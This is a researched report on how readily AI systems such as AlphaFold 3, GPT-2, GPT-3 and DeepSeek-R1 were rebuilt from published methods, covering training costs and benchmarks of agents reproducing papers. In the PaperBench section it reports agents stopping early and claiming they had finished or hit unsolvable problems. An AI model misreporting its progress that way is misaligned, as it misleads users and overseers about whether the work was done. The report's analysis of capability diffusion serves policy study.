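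The Boltz-1 team compared its model with AlphaFold 3 on 541 recent structures and on 66 from CASP15, a prediction contest. The results were similar overall, with AlphaFold 3 slightly more accurate on average, probably because DeepMind had used extra training data for DNA and RNA. The differences on proteins and ligands were within the margin of error. On the 541 structures, 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed checks for physical plausibility (such as realistic bond lengths and no overlapping atoms), compared with 43% for Boltz-1. A later version with a correction procedure, Boltz-1x, reached 97%. The team could run these tests only because DeepMind had by then let academics use AlphaFold 3, which supports the open letter's concern about checking a copy against an original that nobody can use.

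Later versions are weaker evidence about pseudo-code, because their developers could also consult DeepMind's inference code. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described its version in *Protenix*. The OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of academic and industrial partners, released OpenFold3, which AlQuraishi's group had started work on in 2024.

| Version | Date | What the developers started from | Reported accuracy |
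|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 (MIT) | November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's supplement, OpenFold's data | Similar to AlphaFold 3, slightly lower on average |
| Protenix (ByteDance) | January 2025 | AlphaFold 3's published method, some OpenFold code | State of the art, by its developers' account |
| OpenFold3 (OpenFold Consortium) | October 2025, updated March 2026 | Pseudo-code, later DeepMind's code | Competitive on most types of complex, weaker on antibodies |

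AlQuraishi's team had the pseudo-code from the start, but according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, they also "painstakingly dissected AlphaFold3's code". They relied heavily on earlier releases for their training data. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists about 13 million complexes in that data, of which only about 400,000 are measured structures. The rest are predictions that the team generated with the weights of AlphaFold 2 and its multi-protein extension. The team took the rules for how often to draw from each dataset from AlphaFold 3's supplement.

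Sources disagree about whether any of these models fully matches AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, from July 2026, places Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below it. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3 docked antibodies successfully in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models. However, the software vendor Apheris describes a 2026 version of Protenix as the first fully open model to reach AlphaFold 3's level under matched conditions. If that is right, earlier claims of parity were somewhat overstated. The last few points of accuracy may matter to a drug company, but for most questions about misuse, a model that comes close to AlphaFold 3 is nearly as significant as one that equals it.

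### What the successful teams already had

Pseudo-code was enough for an expert team, the MIT group, after a delay of about six months. The open letter had predicted the effort fairly well. But the group also had detailed hyperparameters, public data, OpenFold's ready-made predictions, experience with similar models and enough compute for a full training run. If the training data had been secret or the run had cost a hundred times as much, the 31 algorithms might have been of little use.

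The case also can't show how much later these teams would have succeeded without the pseudo-code. Other groups were already working on the problem. Abramson and colleagues mention RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a general model for biological complexes that another group developed at the same time, although AlphaFold 3 was much more accurate at placing ligands. The supplement probably saved rivals a good deal of trial and error, but some might eventually have built something similar without it.

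There is no comparable evidence for a lone amateur. Ligo's ten-hour run suggests that a small group can get part of the system working cheaply. But Ligo's team first had to correct the pseudo-code and solve the memory problems, and it had borrowed many of the core modules from OpenFold.

However, an amateur no longer needs to rebuild the model from pseudo-code. Wohlwend and colleagues released Boltz-1's training and inference code, weights and data under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Anyone can now download a model much like AlphaFold 3 without applying to DeepMind or accepting the website's limits. The skill and compute needed to use the pseudo-code therefore held others back only until the first capable team published its own version. A developer who relies on that barrier has to consider both what the most skilled readers can build and whether they will share it.

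### The successor to AlphaFold 3

Isomorphic Labs (2026) disclosed much less about its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which it announced on 10 February. The company published a 27-page technical report but kept the system proprietary, so developers of open-source tools had to guess how to achieve similar results, Scientific American reported. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the report contains benchmark results but little about the architecture or training.

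On a hard test with unfamiliar proteins and ligands, IsoDDE succeeded in 50% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in about 23%, according to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. On antibodies, IsoDDE did 2.3 times as well as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as well as Boltz-2. These ratios imply that AlphaFold 3 did more than eight times as well as Boltz-2, so on antibodies the open models were still far behind the system they had copied.

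No outsider can check the figures for IsoDDE. The blogger amorehead points out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that it doesn't even have an API, and expects other companies to feel freer to delay or withhold their software too. They have a commercial reason to do so, because AlphaFold 3's detailed pseudo-code helped others build free competitors within months.

Withholding the method may not have kept Isomorphic ahead for long, though. On 3 July 2026, less than five months after the announcement, the company Aureka released *OpenDDE-Preview* (2026), an open-source model with downloadable weights. Aureka claims the model predicts structures as accurately as IsoDDE. So far it covers only part of what IsoDDE does, namely structure prediction and antibodies, but Aureka plans to add the design of new drug molecules and estimates of how strongly they bind, according to pharmaphorum's *Aureka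 offers open-source AI module for drug discovery*. The developers also warn that the preview is not ready for production use.

If Aureka's claim is correct, a report that disclosed almost no method delayed rivals no longer than AlphaFold 3's pseudo-code had. By 2026 rivals could start from several open models similar to AlphaFold 3, and they knew from Isomorphic's benchmark results that much higher accuracy was possible. But nobody outside Isomorphic can run both systems, so for now the claim is based on comparisons with scores that Isomorphic chose to publish.

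## Rebuilding language models: the part played by data and compute

The MIT team that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had a free archive of measured structures and could afford a full training run. A group that wants to rebuild a large language model may fully understand the method but lack the money to train the model. The method's value to such a group depends on the size of the model and on what other developers have already given away.

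### The price of a training run

A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per weight, which makes about six in all. If a network uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those weights.

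GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. The run then takes about 219,000 chip-hours, or nine days on 1,000 chips, and costs about $440,000. The table applies the same assumptions to two later models, using outside estimates of their compute.

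| Model | Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 219,000 | $440,000 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 14 million | $28 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 350 million | $700 million |

These costs leave out staff, data and failed runs, and failed runs can add a lot. Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million on the slower chips of the time, and that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute in total, including trial and error. Both figures are rough (his 90% range for the total is $15 million to $130 million). He put the cost of the raw training data at only $660,000, and the labour for an average project of this kind at $1.7 million.

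Willison (2024) reported that Karpathy's llm.c program could train the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes, using eight A100 chips and costing $20. By the formula, that run takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and GPT-3 needs 42,000 times as much. Karpathy remarked that the design had hardly changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so someone with a complete program for the small model would know nearly everything about GPT-3's architecture. To train GPT-3, they would still need about $850,000 at the same rate, far more text, and the skill to keep hundreds of chips working together.

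### GPT-2 and the two students

In February 2019, OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2, along with the code for generating text and a paper on the method. According to Crootof, the company was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November.

In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, became the first to release a full-size replication, including the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being difficult to copy. They concluded that many others could copy it, since two students with no experience of language modelling had done so.

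Besides using the paper, the students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built to generate and detect fake news, and kept its hyperparameters almost unchanged. Along with its small models, OpenAI had also released the program that splits text into tokens.

The students had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, but its paper gave few details of how it cleaned them. The students gathered pages from links with more than three upvotes and extracted the text. They then removed Wikipedia articles, near-duplicates, text in other languages and anything under 128 tokens. A sample that OpenAI published later contained documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, so the students had guessed wrong about length. They wrote to OpenAI's researchers several times to clarify details, without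 success.

These differences seem to have mattered little. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most of their test datasets. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The similar scores are good evidence that the models predict text about equally well, but weaker evidence that they write long passages equally well. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing power.

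The rebuild was harder than the students' inexperience suggests, because they had two faculty co-authors, a working program and free compute. Still, withholding the code and data gave OpenAI only months of protection, because a model closely related to GPT-2 was already public. Much of the remaining difficulty was in the engineering. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, contains long complaints about the documentation and error messages for Google's chips and software, which no amount of detail in OpenAI's paper would have fixed.

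The students also released their dataset, OpenWebText. Four years later people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Anyone who now wants to train a model like GPT-2 can skip assembling the dataset, the step that required the most guesswork from the students.

### GPT-3 and the companies that could afford it

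OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the architecture and the main hyperparameters. OpenAI kept the training code, dataset and weights to itself and offered the model through an API. According to Cottier, the first successful explicit attempt to copy GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta published 23 months later.

Other companies had reached the same level sooner without trying to copy GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but didn't publish it for another year. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's study, developers before OPT mostly got models like GPT-3 through incremental research, in which they changed an existing method slightly and trained a comparable or better model of their own. Misuse doesn't require an exact copy, so seven months is the more relevant figure for the best-equipped groups.

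Few groups could rebuild a model like GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, only machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital had publicly built such models, alone or with universities or states. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but reached only a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with about 30% of GPT-3's compute.

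Meta spent far less than OpenAI had. Cottier estimated that OPT's final training run cost $1.7 million and all its compute $6 million, and that the core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Newer chips account for much of the saving, and better public software made the work easier. The project took an estimated 78 days, so most of the 23-month gap had passed before Meta began. A long gap between a publication and its first copy may just mean that the people able to make one were working on something else.

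Meta may not have succeeded in replicating GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had an identical architecture and benchmark scores within 2% of the original's, and he first judged that OPT qualified. Readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT much worse in practice, and Cottier then conceded that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. If OPT does not count, nobody had openly completed a replication of GPT-3 in the period he studied, even though the method was public.

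Rethink Priorities names compute as the main obstacle and machine-learning expertise as the next. Cottier thought one could partly replace the other. He estimated that, with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 in 2022. A budget of $10 million would allow for more mistakes and less efficient training, so four people with two years' relevant experience between them might be enough. Data and algorithms were much smaller obstacles, because text was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public.

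Cottier also estimated the value of particular disclosures. His best guess was that publishing all the hyperparameters of a model like GPT-3 saves a group copying it 8% of the compute, with a range from 1% to 20%. EleutherAI reused GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford a search of its own. He thought that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner and Meta about two weeks sooner. These are one researcher's guesses, but it is plausible that code saves more time for a group with less experience. A group with both the code and the settings would still have to pay for the chips.

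DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but they did not know it was worth building. Google paid less attention to scaling up language models than DeepMind did, and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier therefore ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important accelerator, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools.

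Cottier also estimated that one person could run BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, to generate 150 million words in a day for $240 of compute. The person would need to be a top computer-science graduate who had taken a relevant course and could spend three months on it. He thought that once Meta and the developers of BLOOM had shared their weights, hundreds to thousands of people could run a model like GPT-3 on their own, compared with perhaps a dozen organisations that could build one.

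### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing training details

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-3, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its model R1 in January 2025, along with several smaller models. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explained the method, but early readers found that it lacked many of the settings. DeepSeek did not release its training data or the full training code.

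DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. R1 itself went through further stages that made its answers more readable and improved its performance on other tasks.

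The algorithm, called GRPO, is simple to state. For each question the model writes a group of answers (16 in DeepSeek's case), and a program gives each answer *i* a reward r_i, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. Clipping limits how much any one update can change these probabilities.

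Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that this description wasn't enough to reproduce DeepSeek's result. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the trained model scored 30 on AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. In *DAPO* (2025), they report several problems, including noisy rewards and answers that became nearly identical, and suggest that DeepSeek's paper may have omitted critical details.

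They closed the gap by adding techniques one at a time.

| Change to the training | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO as usually implemented | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off for excessive length | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of the answer | 42 |
| Skip questions that the model always or never gets right | 50 |

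The third row concerns the clip, which at the usual setting of 20% lets an update raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012 but places no effective limit on a token already at 0.9. The model therefore sticks to what it already tends to write and explores too little. The last row follows from the formula for A_i. If all 16 answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the techniques, but with all of them the team passed DeepSeek's 47 in half as many training steps, about two months after R1's release.

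A fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* supports their suspicion. It gives a clip setting for the first stage of R1's training that is far looser than the usual 20%, and warns that a low value can degrade the model's performance. So the early readers did lack a detail that mattered, but a skilled team made up for it by experimenting. That team then published its code, data and settings, so later groups didn't have to repeat the search.

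### Copying R1's answers

Another, cheaper route was distillation, in which a strong model generates solutions to many problems and a smaller model learns to imitate them. DeepSeek had used R1 this way to make its smaller models, but kept the 800,000 training examples private. Because R1's weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could use R1 to generate new examples.

About a week after R1's release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began a project to replace the missing training program and data, as its *Open-R1* explains. *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps: copying DeepSeek's distilled models, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole process of turning an untuned model into a finished one. The project announced on 26 May 2025, four months after R1's release, that it had completed the first step. Its news page does not list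 the other two as complete.

For that step, the project trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 350,000 solutions written by R1, according to Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*. The model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size on three of four tests, and 4.5 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Hugging Face wrote its training commands for a single machine with eight H100 chips, which many universities and small companies could rent.

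Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) reviewed this and many similar efforts in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. The training sets ranged from 817 examples to 1.4 million. Two teams started from Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and reached about 73 on AIME 2024, level with the 72.6 that DeepSeek reported for its own distilled model of that size. Models trained on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples reached 57.

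Those scores may slightly overstate the copies' ability. Zhang and colleagues note that only two of the projects' reports mention a proper check for test problems in the training data, and that several of the datasets contain part of MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of a few points means little. DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 when Hugging Face retested it, compared with the 55.5 DeepSeek had reported.

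These models are not true recreations, because they learned from worked solutions that R1 wrote. If DeepSeek had published only its paper, these teams would have needed another strong reasoning model, or a great deal of human labour, to write those solutions.

### Matching the method without matching the model

*DAPO* reports a score of 50 for a 32-billion-parameter model, which beat DeepSeek's result for a model of that size but was still 28 points below R1-Zero's. Smaller models fell further behind. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the best open reproduction of R1-Zero's method at the time was a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3%.

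The reinforcement-learning projects that Zhang and colleagues list all started from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly Qwen models or DeepSeek's own distilled ones. DeepSeek made R1 from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The projects confirmed that the published method works and filled in missing details, but they did not test whether an outsider could reach R1's full capability from DeepSeek's paper.

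That doesn't mean an outsider would have failed. Anyone who wanted a model as good as R1 could download it, so there was little reason to spend heavily on a copy. GPT-3's weights, however, were unavailable, and several companies spent millions on their own models.

A successful reproduction on a small model is evidence that readers have understood the method, and it produces debugged code that a better-funded group could run on a larger model. But the small model isn't enough for misuse that requires the full model's capability.

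### Disclosure and prices by 2026

In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers of language models, which he named as Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more secretive on average, and they did. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training data and compute, so the figure in the cost table is an outsider's estimate. The *DAPO* team complained that OpenAI also withheld details of o1, its first reasoning model. In 2026 the leading closed developers still publish long test results and safety assessments, but they rarely disclose enough about training for anyone to rebuild a model. Isomorphic did much the same with IsoDDE. Developers of open-weight models tend to explain more, and the fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* is one of the more detailed accounts of how a strong model was trained.

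Rivals therefore learn less from a typical announcement of a leading closed model today than they did from the GPT-3 paper, although researchers may rediscover what a developer leaves out. Meanwhile, the cost of training a model of GPT-3's size has kept falling. Cottier puts it at $12 million for 2020 and $1.7 million for 2022, and the figure in the cost table is $440,000.

Better methods reduce the bill further. In 2022 DeepMind published research, known by the name of its model Chinchilla, that showed how to get more from the same compute by training a smaller model on more text. Cottier worked out that a model could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

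6 × (15 × 10^9) × (1.17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a third of the original compute and would cost about $146,000 at the same assumed prices. In this case, publishing a method reduced the compute needed much more than publishing GPT-3's own code would have.

The cost of matching the leading developers, by contrast, has risen. Grok 4 took an estimated 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. A developer can therefore be right that almost nobody could afford to rebuild its newest model, but only for a while. The cost of the final training run for a model of GPT-3's size fell about sevenfold between 2020 and 2022. At that pace, a $700 million run would cost $10 million after a little over four years. The pace may not continue, since it included the move to a much faster generation of chips, but better training methods could shorten the wait.

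Groups that start from a downloaded model avoid most of this expense. The Open R1 project could train its distilled model on one machine with eight chips because Alibaba had already paid to train the underlying Qwen model. Far more people can therefore use a published method for the later stages of training, where developers now make much of their progress, than one for training a large model from scratch. A developer judging who could use such a method should look at the best models available for download, since the cost of training its own model may be largely irrelevant.

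## AI agents that rebuild systems from papers

In the cases so far, skilled people filled in whatever the paper had left out. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code and use other tools over many steps, can now do part of this work. If they could do it reliably, withholding the code for a published method would offer little protection, even against readers who can't program. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents fully rebuilt only a minority of systems from the text of the papers, and they did much better when they could start from the original code.

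### From a paper to a working program

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a control program runs the commands that the model writes and returns the output, such as an error message or a table of results. The model uses this output to write the next command. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes AiScientist, a system that divides the work among specialised agents. One reads the paper and notes the method, the target numbers and anything ambiguous. Another turns these notes into an ordered plan. A programming agent then installs the software, finds the data and writes the code. An experimenting agent runs the code and compares the results with the paper's. If they don't match, a coordinating agent decides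 whether to change the code, change the settings or go back to the paper.

This last step is difficult because a wrong number can come from a misread paper, badly prepared data, a poor setting or a bug. The agent may also wait hours for a result, and by then it needs a record of what it has tried. AiScientist's agents keep their plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files, the system's score on PaperBench, a test of replicating papers, fell by 6.4 points.

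Mistakes in reading the paper can also spread through the whole program. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by having a model write a detailed specification before any agent writes code. The specification lists the components, their inputs and outputs, the parameters and the evaluation method, and links each entry to the passage it came from. A person can correct it before a strong model splits the work into small pieces for cheaper models. The specification is much like the code-like description that Raff found in only 17 of 255 papers, so an agent may be able to supply some of the detail that papers leave out, although the model still has to guess where the paper gives no information.

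### PaperBench

In April 2025, OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents try to rebuild from scratch the experiments in 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agents could browse the internet but were not allowed to look at the original code. Starace and colleagues checked the logs for violations of this rule and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

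An author of each paper helped to write its marking scheme. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 requirements of three types: that the code implements a step correctly, that the step ran, and that the result matches the paper. Another language model judges whether the agent has met each requirement, and the score is the weighted share met. An agent could therefore score 25% without reproducing a quarter of the papers, for example by writing a good deal of correct code for all of them but matching hardly any results.

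The best agent in the main test, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues took away o1's ability to stop and told it to work in small steps, its score rose to 24.4%. The same agent scored 43.4% in a version of the test that marks the code but not the results.

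Eight machine learning PhD students and graduates tried to replicate some of the same papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. At first o1 was ahead because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after a day.

Both the agents and the people had help that an ordinary reader lacks, because the original authors had clarified unclear points in each paper in writing. Raff's experience with authors who answered his emails suggests that these clarifications may have helped a good deal.

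More recent systems score somewhat higher and cost far less to run.

| System | Score | Reported cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| o1, unable to stop early (2025) | 24.4% | about $400 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (2026) | 29.5% | $33 |
| GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a simple agent (2026) | 22.6% | $5 |
| GLM-5 in AiScientist (2026) | 33.7% | $12 |
| CLEAR (2026) | 29.9% | $8 |

The gain since 2025 is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues, who tested the three systems in the middle rows, graded the work with a newer model and gave the agents a different chip and 24 hours instead of 12. The 33.7% also covers all 20 papers, so it can't be compared with the human score, which covers only three. Newer models may also have seen the original code in training, because it is online for almost all of these papers.

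The two results for GLM-5 are easier to compare because the model is the same, and it scored about 50% higher when Chen and colleagues organised its work better. A developer who tests a model in a simple agent may therefore underestimate what other people could do with it. Scores also varied between papers, from 8% to 61% for GLM-5 in AiScientist, so an average is a poor guide to whether an agent could rebuild any particular system.

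### AutoExperiment

Raff started with no code, but developers sometimes publish most of a program and withhold the important parts. AutoExperiment, introduced in *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, June 2025), tests how well agents fill such gaps. The researchers took the working code of four papers and removed functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program, from a pool of 85 that averaged 26 lines each. Agents received the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. They passed if all their results were within 5% of the original program's.

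With one function missing, the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing, it passed 9.6%, and with five missing, most of the models almost never passed.

Much of this drop would happen even if each missing function were no harder than the first. If an agent writes a function correctly with probability *p*, and its successes are independent, its chance of writing all *n* functions correctly is

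P(all correct) = p^n

For *p* = 0.365, this gives 13% for two functions and 0.6% for five, not far from what Kim and colleagues observed. By the same formula, better models could close the gap quickly. An agent that gets 90% of functions right would complete a set of five 59% of the time and a set of 20 only 12% of the time. At 99%, it would complete the set of 20 about 82% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real functions aren't independent and an agent can go back and fix mistakes, but it shows why an agent can write pieces of a program quite well and still fail to rebuild the whole.

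Kim and colleagues also hid the paper from an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With one function missing from the code, the agent's success rate was almost the same without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), often because the agent could infer the function from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, the agent failed every time without the paper. Removing one crucial function from published code may therefore offer little protection, even if the paper doesn't describe it.

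Debugging helped a lot. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. They then got the program to run in 29.1% of runs, but the repaired code was correct in only 18.6% of runs, so a program that runs may still be wrong. Repeated attempts also helped. With five tries at each task, GPT-4o succeeded at least once on 48.2% of tasks. Someone who can recognise a successful try would get the full benefit, but when Kim and colleagues asked the model to choose, only part of the gain remained.

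The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and each run had a limit of 30 minutes and $1. Current agents would probably do much better when the code is missing one or two functions. The finding that code is often a better guide than the paper is more likely to remain true.

### RECLAIM

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) compares papers by what their authors released. The researchers selected 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, another leading machine-learning meeting. For each paper, they picked the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and fixed the number to reproduce before any agent started. For one paper, which presents a more efficient way to adapt an image model, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of test images.

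The agent received the paper, any supplement, links to whatever the authors had released, the target number, and up to 96 hours of computing time on an H100 chip. Claude Sonnet 5 then traced each number the agent reported to the run that produced it, and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. Human graders who marked the same runs mostly agreed with its verdicts.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers | Best agent's successes |
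|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the finished system | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, though the datasets were public | Write the program from the paper | 33 | 5 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, had the best results in the first two rows, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best in the last. All four models did worst without code. The evidence that missing weights matter is weaker, because DeepSeek's fall from 41% to 27% could be chance and the other three models did about as well in the second row as in the first. Training a new model was affordable because these experiments were small, but it would not be for a leading language model.

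The rows contain different papers, so the gap between 41% and 15% is not purely the effect of missing code. Authors who don't release code may also write less careful descriptions or study methods that are harder to run. The rows group papers by what was released, not by how well the method was described, so they don't show whether good pseudo-code would have helped. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would have inflated the results in the first two rows.

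Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. The 15% therefore comes from cheap, mostly open-weight models that each had one try per paper, and the strongest closed models may well do better. Without the authors' code, Raff reproduced 63.5% of the papers he tried, but some took him years and he used different criteria.

In the failed runs, the agents usually stopped too soon, as o1 had done on PaperBench, rather than running out of compute. Unsuccessful runs used an average of 29% of their budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used only 6.2% of the available computing time and reproduced 1 target in 48 attempts. A user who tells the agent to keep working after its first answer might get better results from the same model.

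The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Agents that succeeded typically checked a component against a published result before spending much computing time on it. Detailed results therefore help people and agents rebuild a system, even when the paper explains the method poorly, by showing whether each part works.

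In another 76 runs the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts on the same computers for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake, the hardware had made a difference or the paper was wrong. Some of these programs may still be usable, as with Raff's failed attempts. For papers with code but no weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 each got at least a partial result about two-thirds of the time.

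The attempts were cheap, at $12 each on average, or $66 per confirmed success.

### What the strongest models can do

In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), UniPat AI tested some of the closed models missing from RECLAIM, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It asked them to reproduce 93 papers, mostly from fields such as chemistry, materials science and antenna design. The agents received the paper, a task description and the specialised software. UniPat AI then reran each submitted program from scratch and counted a paper as fully reproduced if the new results earned more than 90% of the marks.

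The best agent fully reproduced 13 papers (14%), and 71 papers were not reproduced by any agent. Average marks were much higher, between 28% and 59%. The agents often built and ran a reasonable model but failed to show that the result supported the paper's claim. Earlier in the year, agents in *PRBench* (2026) failed to reproduce any of 30 physics papers from start to finish. Neither result transfers directly to AI systems, because these experiments require knowledge of physics or chemistry as well as programming. Still, the results make it unlikely that the best models can reliably rebuild any system they read about.

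In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv ran a larger and looser trial, inviting people to reproduce that year's ICML papers with coding agents. In 19 days, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim it considered in 12% (266 papers). Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Hugging Face let participants use a toy version of an experiment only when the real one was unavailable or impractical, so some of the unconfirmed claims may have been too expensive to test.

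Reproducing a published number is also a stricter goal than building something that works equally well. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gave 11 agents six AI-building tasks, including several stages of training, and compared the results with human-built systems on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, post-training. In the first stage of training, the model it trained reached a perplexity of 12.8, compared with 14.2 for the human-built one (lower is better). On average, closed models scored about twice as high as open-weight ones.

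This kind of result may be more relevant to misuse, which doesn't require an exact copy. If strong agents can match the original's performance by their own methods, omissions in a published description matter less. But in these tasks the agent has a score it can keep improving, while a reader working from a paper on a new method may have no such guide until most of the system works.

### Starting from working code

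Agents are much more reliable when they have the original program. CORE-Bench tests whether they can rerun published code and recover the results. On its hardest tasks, no agent scored above 21% in 2024, but one built on a late-2025 model reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and the maintainers then declared the test solved. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 got between 92.6% and 94.5% of tasks right across 54 papers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex got at most 65.3%. Many of the difficulties came from outdated or incompatible software, which the Claude agent repaired without help.

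RECLAIM's best rate with code, data and weights was 41%, lower than these figures, but its agents had to find the right experiment and get unfamiliar software running on a different type of computer, whereas CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work. Salunkhe and colleagues went through the records and found that in 58 of RECLAIM's 73 successful runs, the agent ran the authors' own main program.

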